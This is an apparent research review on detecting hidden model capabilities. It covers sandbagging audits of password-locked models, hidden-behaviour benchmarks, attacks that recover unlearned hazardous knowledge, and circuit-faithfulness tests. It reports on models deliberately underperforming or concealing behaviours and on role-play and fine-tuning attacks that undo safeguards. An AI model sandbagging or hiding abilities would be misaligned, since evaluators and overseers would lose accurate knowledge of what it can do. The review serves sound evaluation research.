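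Prompting was no more reliable. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar did. The prompts did raise Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 8 points, which helped the team identify it in the first phase.

Training gave the clearest results. For each task it tested, the blue team fine-tuned the model on one correct solution from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. This raised Cedar's scores above its scores with the password. The team ran out of time before it could try the same on Oak's hacking exercises, and it wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak. In a test after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. That makes R about 2.7, so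 the training must have done more than undo the lock.

Harmless models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the trusted model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. The rules required each sandbagger to hide at least 10 points on some task, so a gain of that size doesn't show whether a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do could fine-tune every model before testing it. Finding out whether a model deceives its developers would still require distinguishing sandbaggers from harmless models.

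Training to remove sandbagging has to cover the right task. Training Cedar on one solved science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. But training Oak on tasks that it performed honestly recovered almost nothing on the one where it was sandbagging. Similarly, in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, recovery spread well between locked subjects, but training on subjects outside the lock helped little. If a model hides one narrow ability, evaluators may be able to recover it only if they already suspect that ability and can demonstrate it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had exposed sandbagging in some earlier experiments, recovered nothing from either sandbagger.

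### What passive observation and probes can detect

Passive search can detect some kinds of sandbagging from the pattern of a model's results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to look for combinations of successes and failures that would be unusual for an honest test-taker. With the threshold set to falsely flag 10% of 171 genuine models, the method flagged 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on selected items, and 29 of 30 in which a trigger set off the underperformance.

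It did much worse when the model underperformed evenly across the test, flagging 11 of 31 runs. Seven of those 11 came from the ten runs that gave the model an incentive to do badly. It flagged four of the other 21 (19%), which is not far above the false-alarm rate. A model like Cedar would probably be even harder to catch this way, because it copies a real model's pattern of mistakes.

Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, in this case for signs of dishonesty. The blue team's probes gave consistently high readings on Cedar across many tasks, which made them the best method of the first phase. However, they also gave high readings on Baobab's double negatives, and they did not respond to sandbagging at all on Oak. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on the correct warning about Cedar.

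*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* gives a good reason for that distrust. Probes achieved 89% recall in a test that mixed text from different models, but only 2% in comparisons within one model, because they had learned to identify the model. Checking whether a model behaves consistently in different contexts did better, with 67% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes, in a brief review of the field, that probes work differently on different models and generalise poorly between types of deception.

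Asking a model whether it is sandbagging can produce false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B falsely answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and that of Llama 3.1 8B to 6. Three other ordinary models answered all 11 correctly.

### Recall depends on how the secret was planted

In *AuditBench*, a much larger set of models hides behaviours instead of abilities. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They used two methods to plant the behaviour and two to stop the model from confessing it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each investigation.

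The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of investigations using only ordinary chat. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many different openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations were generally less useful, and steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any. The success rates are also higher than they would be for a single verdict, because the agent had ten guesses.

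The averages don't show how much the results varied by planting method. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less when models had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers used the stronger method of discouraging confessions. The same search can therefore have high recall on one set of planted models and low recall on another. Nobody knows which set, if either, resembles a model that learned to conceal something without anyone planting it.

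### From planted models to natural concealment

A model trained to hide an ability is a useful test of search methods only if the ability is still present and not too easy to extract. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that if a few prompts are enough to unlock the ability, a successful search shows only that it was poorly hidden. If the training destroyed the ability, a failed search provides no evidence about the method. By this standard, the quick recovery of abilities from ordinary password-locked models is weak evidence that the same methods would work on a more capable model with its own reasons to hide something.

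Concealment that arises naturally could be harder to undo than locks that researchers install, for several reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their locks by fine-tuning models that already had the ability, and such late changes may be superficial. To check this, they trained very small networks on a toy task, some with the lock from the start and others with the lock added afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though they still did not need much. The strong behaviour may also have been unusually easy to recover because the researchers had trained the models to show it when given the password. A model might also resist the training meant to reveal its abilities, which would make a low score after fine-tuning much less reassuring.

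Finding good demonstrations is a more immediate problem. In the auditing game, they came from a model stronger than the ones under test. For the most capable models, no stronger model exists, and evaluators may not be able to write the solutions themselves. Finke and colleagues tested this situation with a strong model that looks for security flaws in code and a weaker one that stands in for its human overseer. On the hard flaws, the strong model succeeded about 71% of the time before the researchers trained it to withhold them, while the overseer succeeded about 8% of the time. Such an overseer can offer mostly poor demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that recovery from poor demonstrations was incomplete. Reinforcement learning is still possible if someone can grade the answers, but the model must sometimes give good ones.

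Natural concealment could also be easier to detect. Cedar and Oak had their rules for sandbagging trained directly into them, so they never had to reason about when to underperform or how to do it convincingly. A model without such training would probably have to reason about this during the evaluation, and evaluators might be able to read that reasoning. In a practice round, the blue team caught a planted model that had learned to sandbag from explicit instructions, because it made obviously intentional mistakes. Taylor and Bloom, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, add that their main sandbaggers probably had little idea that they were underperforming, which may have made direct questioning less effective.

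They also concede that a password-locked model doesn't differ in structure from a harmless model that evaluators have tested badly, because in both cases some change to the prompt would improve the score. Some of the blue team's false alarms may therefore have been real discoveries of ability that was unmeasured but not deliberately hidden. If so, the training measures ability better than its false alarms suggest, but it is no better at identifying deception.

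Evidence from models not trained to sandbag is scarce. The post *model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* describes an experiment with 494 requests for medical advice, each in two versions. One version contained an incidental detail implying that the user was doing something wrong, such as pocketing charity donations, and the other contained an innocent detail of similar length. After excluding refusals and answers that dwelt on ethics, the researchers found that models gave less advice to users who seemed malicious, but that the advice they gave was no less accurate.

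The effects were small and inconsistent, and the researchers can't rule out other explanations. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, the suspicious details made no difference to accuracy, apart from formatting errors by two Llama models. If the shorter answers are a form of sandbagging, this form is far easier to undo than a password lock, because an evaluator only has to remove the suspicious details. It could also be easier to miss, because a test that checked only whether each statement was correct would not detect it.

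## Does a model still contain what it was made to unlearn?

A developer who uses unlearning wants to remove knowledge from a model, but usually has only a low score as evidence that it is gone. A password-locked model also gets a low score, even though it is built to keep the ability it hides. For unlearning, the developer collects a forget set of texts on the subject to remove and a retain set of texts on what the model should still handle. Training then worsens the model's performance on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set.

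The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Specialists wrote its biology questions about knowledge that is related to dangerous work but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, and a score near chance (25%) normally counts as successful unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. An attack that raises a model's score from 25% to 40% may therefore only have made the model better at taking tests, whereas a score of 65% is hard to explain without knowledge of biology.

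### What unlearning changes

Some unlearning methods train on the model's outputs. Gradient ascent, the simplest, runs ordinary training backwards and makes the forget texts less probable. Other methods train on activations. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe how the best known of these, RMU, redirects the activations on forget texts towards a random vector. Let h(x) be the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads text x, h₀(x) the activations of the original model, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets its length. Training then minimises

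α × (average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set) + β × (average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set),

where α and β set the balance between forgetting and retaining. The first term drags the activations on forget texts to an arbitrary point, so the later layers receive noise. The second keeps the activations on retained texts where they were.

A model can satisfy this formula by garbling the activations at one layer, even if its weights still hold the facts. Dang and colleagues also show that the direction need not be random. On the model Zephyr-7B, shifting the activations in a random direction cut accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.4% to 25.6%. Shifting them in a direction associated with truthful answers cut accuracy to 28.2% and raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%.

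If the facts are still in the weights, a little more training might bring them back. Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). Unlearning had cut a model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on just five samples raised it to 62.4%. Fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material also recovered most of what RMU, an unlearning method, had suppressed.

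### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues made a much broader comparison, attacking 65 models in eleven ways. They produced 64 of the models by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving the model at eight points during each training run. The other was a publicly released model.

Five of the attacks changed only the input. Two used gradients to choose tokens, one used the model's token probabilities, and one had a second language model write and revise the text. The fifth was a manually written heading that presented the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts. The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either general encyclopedia text or biology papers.

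An input attack tailored to one question can make a model print a particular letter regardless of what knowledge it contains. To avoid this, Che and colleagues required each attack to find a single addition to the input that worked across all the questions. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the version of each model that best combined forgetting with general ability. The last column gives R, the share of the lost score that the attack recovered, as in the sandbagging experiments.

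| Method | What the training does | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Share recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% | – |
| ELM | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on forget texts, lowers it on retained ones | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| RR (circuit breaking) | Reroutes activations on forget texts | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
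| RepNoise | Makes activations on forget texts resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% |
| PB&J | Removes selected components of the activations | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% |
| RMU + LAT | RMU, while an attacker disturbs the activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| RMU | Moves activations towards a random vector | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| TAR | Trains against a simulated fine-tuning attacker | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |

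The input attacks raised the scores of RR, RepNoise and PB&J by only one or two points, which is within the margin of error for a test of about a thousand questions. A developer who ran only those attacks would have had good reason to trust all three methods, but tampering raised their scores to between 64% and 66%. No input attack raised an unlearned model's score above the 46% that the longest-answer trick achieves, whereas the best tampering attack did for every method except TAR. The input attacks also raised the original model's score from 70% to 75%, so part of their effect on the unlearned models was probably better test-taking.

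TAR's resistance came at a high price. On a test of conversational ability scored from 0 to 1, the TAR model got 0.12, against 0.78 for the original. GradDiff did almost as badly. Che and colleagues account for such damage with an unlearning score. If W is accuracy on the WMDP questions and U is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, the score is

[(W before − W after) − (U before − U after)] / (W before − 0.25).

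A perfect method scores 1, because it reduces W to chance and leaves U alone. RR came closest at 0.96, while TAR scored only 0.09. But the formula uses scores from before any attack, so RR's 0.96 doesn't reflect the 91% of the lost score that tampering recovered.

Fine-tuning recovered the unlearned knowledge quickly. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps (updates of the weights) and 128 examples. But their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples, so some of the highest scores may have needed more than 16 steps. The shortest attack took a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology from the retain data, and raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. So little training on harmless text seems unlikely to have taught the models the hazardous material again. By comparison, one of the gradient-guided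 input attacks ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times.

### A stand-in for prompts nobody has written yet

The tampering results apply directly to models whose weights are public, and may also help evaluators of models that outsiders can only prompt. Evaluators can't run a prompt attack that nobody has invented, but they might be able to estimate its effect from a stronger kind of intervention. Che and colleagues tested this by using their five input attacks, which none of the unlearning methods had trained against, as substitutes for unforeseen ones. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best input attack.

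Co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that the rest of the team could not inspect. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

Fine-tuning usually recovers more than prompts do, so it overestimates what a prompt attack will recover and underestimates the model's robustness to prompts. This makes it a cautious measure and a possible source of safety margins. The paper reverses the direction of this error when it describes fine-tuning as a way to "over-estimate" robustness to prompts.

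If a model's weights are secure, a developer who reports its tampering score as its vulnerability to users may greatly overstate that vulnerability. For RepNoise, the best input attack reached 30% and tampering reached 65%. Nobody knows whether some undiscovered prompt would reach 65%, 45% or only 31%.

The estimate can also be too low, since the private prompt attack beat fine-tuning on five of the 65 models. All 65 descend from the same original model, and most are snapshots of the same few training runs, so the 64 successes amount to far fewer than 64 independent confirmations.

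An evaluator may instead want to know which of several models is most vulnerable to prompts. Milder tampering was more useful for this, because models that regained a lot of what they had unlearned after losing some weights, or after fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, including the private attack. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict how well the most successful input attack would do. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between prediction and result from 0.77 to 0.83.

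Part of the benefit comes from using different kinds of attack. The success rates of the input attacks were closely correlated across the 65 models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so someone who has already run four of these attacks will learn little from a fifth. The success rates of the tampering attacks correlated less closely with those of the input attacks and with one another.

Predictions for new attacks did not extend well to new questions. Scores on the institute's own test of biological knowledge correlated with WMDP scores at 0.64. Once Che and colleagues accounted for that correlation, most of the tampering results predicted little about how a model would do on the institute's test.

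### Good scores before the attack

Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts, because they then know where the model learned them. The benchmark TOFU contains 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then make it unlearn a few. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to two authors, or 40 questions, in a model with 3 billion weights. One method, SimNPO, scored 0.999 out of 1 on forget quality.

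Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the two authors. A value near 1 means the test detected no difference. With only 40 questions, a test can easily miss a difference, but SimNPO also scored 0.924 when the researchers removed 10 authors and 0.984 when they removed 20. By this measure, it resembled a model that had never learned the facts.

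Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model write prompts in eight styles, such as role-play or false claims of authority, and revise the ones that failed. On average, 74.7% of attacks on the SimNPO model succeeded, compared with 87.5% on a model that had not unlearned anything. For three other unlearning methods, the success rates were between 72.8% and 84.3%. Even the plainest style, which asked for the full factual answer based on the model's training data, succeeded 80% of the time against SimNPO.

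These rates are probably too high. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the truth it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. A human checked ten of the answers and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the model had made up a plausible falsehood and the judge counted it as a leak. A model that had never read about the authors would also invent such answers, so scoring one for comparison would show how much of the 74.7% reflects retained knowledge. The paper's main example is also weak, because a model could guess from the name alone that an author called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. But other leaks are hard to explain as guesses. One unlearned model named the literary prize the same author had won, in the exact words of the reference answer.

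*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared an optimised search with repeated sampling. In the search, a second language model writes 1,500 versions of a prompt, and each version gets a score for how much of the hidden answer it brings out. The search keeps the best 20, writes variations on them and repeats the process, using up to 4,220 prompts per question. The table gives the share of questions on which models treated with two similar unlearning methods revealed the answer.

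| Search | WMDP biology: NPO | WMDP biology: SimNPO | TOFU: NPO | TOFU: SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, asked once | 25% | 22% | 4.75% | 2% |
| 1,000 repeated samples | 44% | 26% | 18.75% | 45.25% |
| Optimised search | 60% | 33% | 36.25% | 60% |

With the plain question, NPO and SimNPO looked similar, with SimNPO slightly ahead on both benchmarks. Under the optimised search, SimNPO was far more resistant than NPO on WMDP and far less resistant on TOFU. When Rybak and colleagues fine-tuned the models on some of the WMDP material, models unlearned with either method relearned it at a similar pace, so that test didn't reveal the difference either. On TOFU, SimNPO scored better than NPO on three standard metrics of forgetting, even though it leaked more. The two benchmarks used models of different sizes, which may help explain why the order reversed.

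The WMDP column is harder to interpret. A model that guessed at random on each try would pick the right one of four options at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. The search also used the correct answers to write and score its prompts. A high success rate on WMDP may therefore mean only that prompts can easily sway the model's choice. This is less of a problem on TOFU, where the model has to write the answer itself. One model trained to say it didn't know leaked none of the answers when asked once, 4.75% of them in 1,000 samples, and 22% under the optimised search. Part of that last increase may come from the larger number of tries.

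Since the result depends so much on the attack, it would help to detect the knowledge without attacking the model. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activations on questions about a subject with those on the same questions with the names removed. If the model knows the subject, the names should shift the activations in a consistent direction. The method distinguished Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested. After unlearning, the consistency of the shift correlated with how much an attack could recover, positively for some attacks and negatively for others. Evaluators therefore can't yet use this consistency to decide whether an unlearned model is safe.

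### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove the hazardous texts before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with circuit breaking or other safeguards added after training. Earlier attacks had usually undone those safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as we would expect if filtering had kept the knowledge out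 and circuit breaking had only blocked access to it.

The resistance has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which many attackers could afford. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so there was less knowledge to keep out than in a leading model. Always picking the longest answer scores almost as well, so they relied on two cleaner versions of the test. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

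The cleaner tests were useful when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models' activations. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model could not see the options. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice results might have concluded that the filter had let the knowledge through.

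Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The danger may be modest in practice, since someone who can supply the passage can also read the answer in it.

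Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether developers can do better than filtering. They trained small models of up to about 1 billion weights and used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to fine-tune the model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

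| Defence, largest model | Tokens the attacker needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The experiments in the first row and in *Deep Ignorance* measure different things, so their results can both be right, even though one filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens and the others stayed behind for 300 million. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that this happened. Their second-largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model at predicting papers after 120,000 tokens. Its loss on the answers to medical questions was then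 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than the initial gap of 1.37. The small token counts therefore don't show that filtering fails to keep knowledge out.

These results do show that a safeguard's apparent strength depends on what the attacker has to achieve. The 20-fold improvement is also less impressive in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is only 51 steps at about 41,000 tokens per step. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens an attacker needed rose more than fivefold, but the developer's training data grew ninefold. The attack therefore fell from about 0.017% of the original training tokens to 0.010%.

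Glarou and Jaggi also found that suppression can make a model perform worse without making it any harder to restore. An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights, and it keeps a running record of past gradients. In one version of their method, ordinary training and suppression shared this record, and in another each had its own. Before any attack, the shared version was far worse at predicting medical papers. Its loss was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, while the separate version's was 0.47 above. Yet the attacker needed 1.62 times as many tokens as with filtering alone to restore the shared version, and 1.66 times as many to restore the separate one. Nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

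The attacker's choice of optimiser also affects how quickly an attack progresses. Glarou and Jaggi trained their main models mostly with the Muon optimiser, and found that an attacker who used the more established AdamW made slower progress than one who also used Muon. They gave the attacker the matching optimiser and searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each step, separately for each model. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for their long attack, so an attack with a better-tuned rate might need fewer than 10,000 steps. An evaluator who attacks a Muon-trained model only with AdamW could mistake slow progress caused by the mismatch for evidence of a strong safeguard.

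## Do circuits found on typical inputs hold on unusual ones?

A model can keep knowledge that its ordinary answers no longer reveal, and an explanation of how it works can similarly miss connections that matter only on unusual prompts. Researchers usually look for a circuit by measuring the average effect of each part of the network on a set of similar prompts. Suppose that cutting one connection changes the output by 0.5 on 2% of the prompts and not at all on the rest, while cutting another changes it by 0.02 on every prompt. The average effects are 0.01 and 0.02. A researcher who keeps only the connections with the largest averages will drop the first before the second, even though its effect is 25 times as large on some prompts. The resulting circuit can score well on average while leaving out a connection the model uses.

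### Replacing everything outside the circuit

Much of this research is on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. Its main components are 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Researchers specify a circuit by listing some of these components or some of the connections between them.

The best-known circuit covers indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a clean prompt like this one and on a corrupted prompt that lacks the pattern, such as one with three different names. They then run the clean prompt again but overwrite every signal outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run (*MechRL*, 2026). The circuit is *faithful* if this barely changes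 the output.

A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If M(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and C(t) the probability it gives when only the circuit works normally, the divergence is

D = Σ M(t) ln(M(t)/C(t)), summed over all tokens.

The divergence measures how many times more probable the full model makes each token than the circuit does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over tokens with the most weight on those the full model makes most probable. It is zero when the outputs are identical. If the full model is almost certain of one token, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 150.

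### Three circuits, a million pairs each

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits on their worst cases as well as on average. The first circuit identifies indirect objects. The second is for a docstring task, in which a four-layer model names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. The third is for a greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. For each circuit, the researchers paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs.

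The original tests had matched the prompts more closely. In the indirect-object task, the clean and corrupted sentences mentioned the same place and the same gift. The researchers also ran a million matched pairs per task.

| Circuit | Mixed pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Matched pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
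| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Mixing the pairs raised the mean divergence for indirect objects almost ninefold, so the pairing accounts for much of the divergence in the left half of the table. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixing because the published explanation of this circuit involves only names. If that explanation is complete, changing the place or gift in the corrupted sentence should have no effect.

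Some of the mixed results look wrong as printed. In two of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit and the model have the same top token, which is the correct name. The top token among GPT-2's 50,257 must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, so the divergence can't exceed about 11 when the model is nearly certain, but the paper gives 13.35 and 13.50. The matched results don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion about two of the circuits. In all ten of the worst matched indirect-object examples, the model predicted the right name and the circuit repeated the giver's name.

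The greater-than circuit does much better, although its maximum on mixed pairs is 2.5 times its mean, close to the ratios of 2.8 and 3.1 for the other two. Its worst cases come largely from a difference in how many endings the two prompts allow. A prompt with the year 1694 allows only five, 95 to 99, while a corrupted prompt with the year 1601 allows 98. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit over the 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3, which is a large part of the 5.31. In each of the ten worst mixed pairs, the circuit and the model still gave the highest probability to the same ending. A ratio of maximum to mean can therefore be misleading unless someone also reads the outputs.

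### Kisses, necklaces and basketballs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the indirect-object circuit often failed when the gift was a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active when the gift is romantic. Grouping all the prompts by gift supported the pattern, since these two had especially high divergences in the worst cases. But the dataset has only eight gifts, and four of the ten worst mixed pairs involve a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman and the corrupted sentence contains only men's names, so gender might explain these cases as well as romance does.

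Stronger evidence that the gift matters came two years later from Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They tested the same published circuit on the rare prompts where GPT-2 small itself picks the wrong name, 884 out of 100,000. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Over all the prompts, agreement is still

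0.9912 × 99.5% + 0.0088 × 15.2% ≈ 98.8%.

A researcher who looked only at that figure would have little reason to suspect that the circuit misses most of the model's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts and restored attention heads at 63 combinations of head and position. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors. When the researchers replaced the information that the restored heads took from the gift with what they would have taken from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The restored heads therefore carry information about the gift that affects the circuit's answer. The experiment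 doesn't show which property of the gift matters, so the romantic explanation remains a guess.

The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits miss them. On a set of science questions where 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Models also tend to make mistakes when their top answers score almost the same, and any disturbance can flip those answers. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap between the two reproduction rates shrank or disappeared on some of the science questions, but part of it remained on the task of identifying indirect objects.

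### How many samples bound a percentile?

A sample can give an upper bound on a percentile of the divergence, though not on the worst divergence, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how large the sample must be.

To bound the p-th percentile, draw n independent pairs, sort their divergences from low to high, and take the one at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. The chance that this value is at least as large as the true percentile is

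P(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y has a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p.

Y counts the draws that fall below the true percentile. For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, the researchers need 1,049 samples. The position is then 1,044, the sixth-largest value. About ten of the 1,049 draws should come from the worst 1% of pairs, and the chance that fewer than six do is only 5%. If at least six do, the sixth-largest value is one of them and so lies above the 99th percentile.

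Bounding a percentile further into the tail takes more samples. The 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005, takes 31,236. The formula also requires independent draws, but the million mixed pairs reused the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count them as only 1,000 samples. That gives about 93% confidence in the bound on the 99th percentile. The bound doesn't limit how high values in the remaining 1% can go. For indirect objects, the 99th percentile was 9.25, and the sample contained a pair at 14.64.

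### One task can use several mechanisms

Like the rule of three, a percentile bound covers only the kind of prompts that the researcher sampled. The indirect-object prompts all follow a few templates. To test what happens when the template changes, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every connection cut.

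Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. The transfer worked in one direction in 86 pairs and failed in both in 7. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so these totals mostly reflect that task. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. One circuit, found on prompts that asked about the first object, scored 0.93 on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. In the simplest task, continuing a repeated sequence, circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs.

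A more varied dataset may not solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of arithmetic and entity binding, the circuit they found scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. But the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and 98% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. The search had merged two mechanisms into one circuit that looked faithful. If only a few of the examples use a mechanism, averaging could remove some of its connections, as in the example of the two connections.

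Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. This method largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that showed no transfer. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

### The replacement changes the score

A circuit can also score low because of how it is tested. Researchers can overwrite the signals outside the circuit with zeros, an average over many prompts, or values from one corrupted prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because nothing makes it a neutral value for the network.

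The original study of the indirect-object circuit reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with several reasonable variations and got results ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. For example, if the model's gap is 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 3, averaging the gaps first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. The 100% hides how far off the circuit is on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's results also varied widely between prompts, and they urge researchers to report the worst case alongside the average.

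They argue that the value used to overwrite a connection partly determines what a circuit has to explain. In one tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, a connection carried information about the position of each token. That information is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so overwriting the connection with its corrupted value changes nothing, and the circuit can leave it out. Overwriting the connection with zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include it. Corrupted prompts can also hide part of a mechanism in language tasks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example in which both prompts of each pair use the same variable name, so the test misses whichever part of the model copies that name into the answer.

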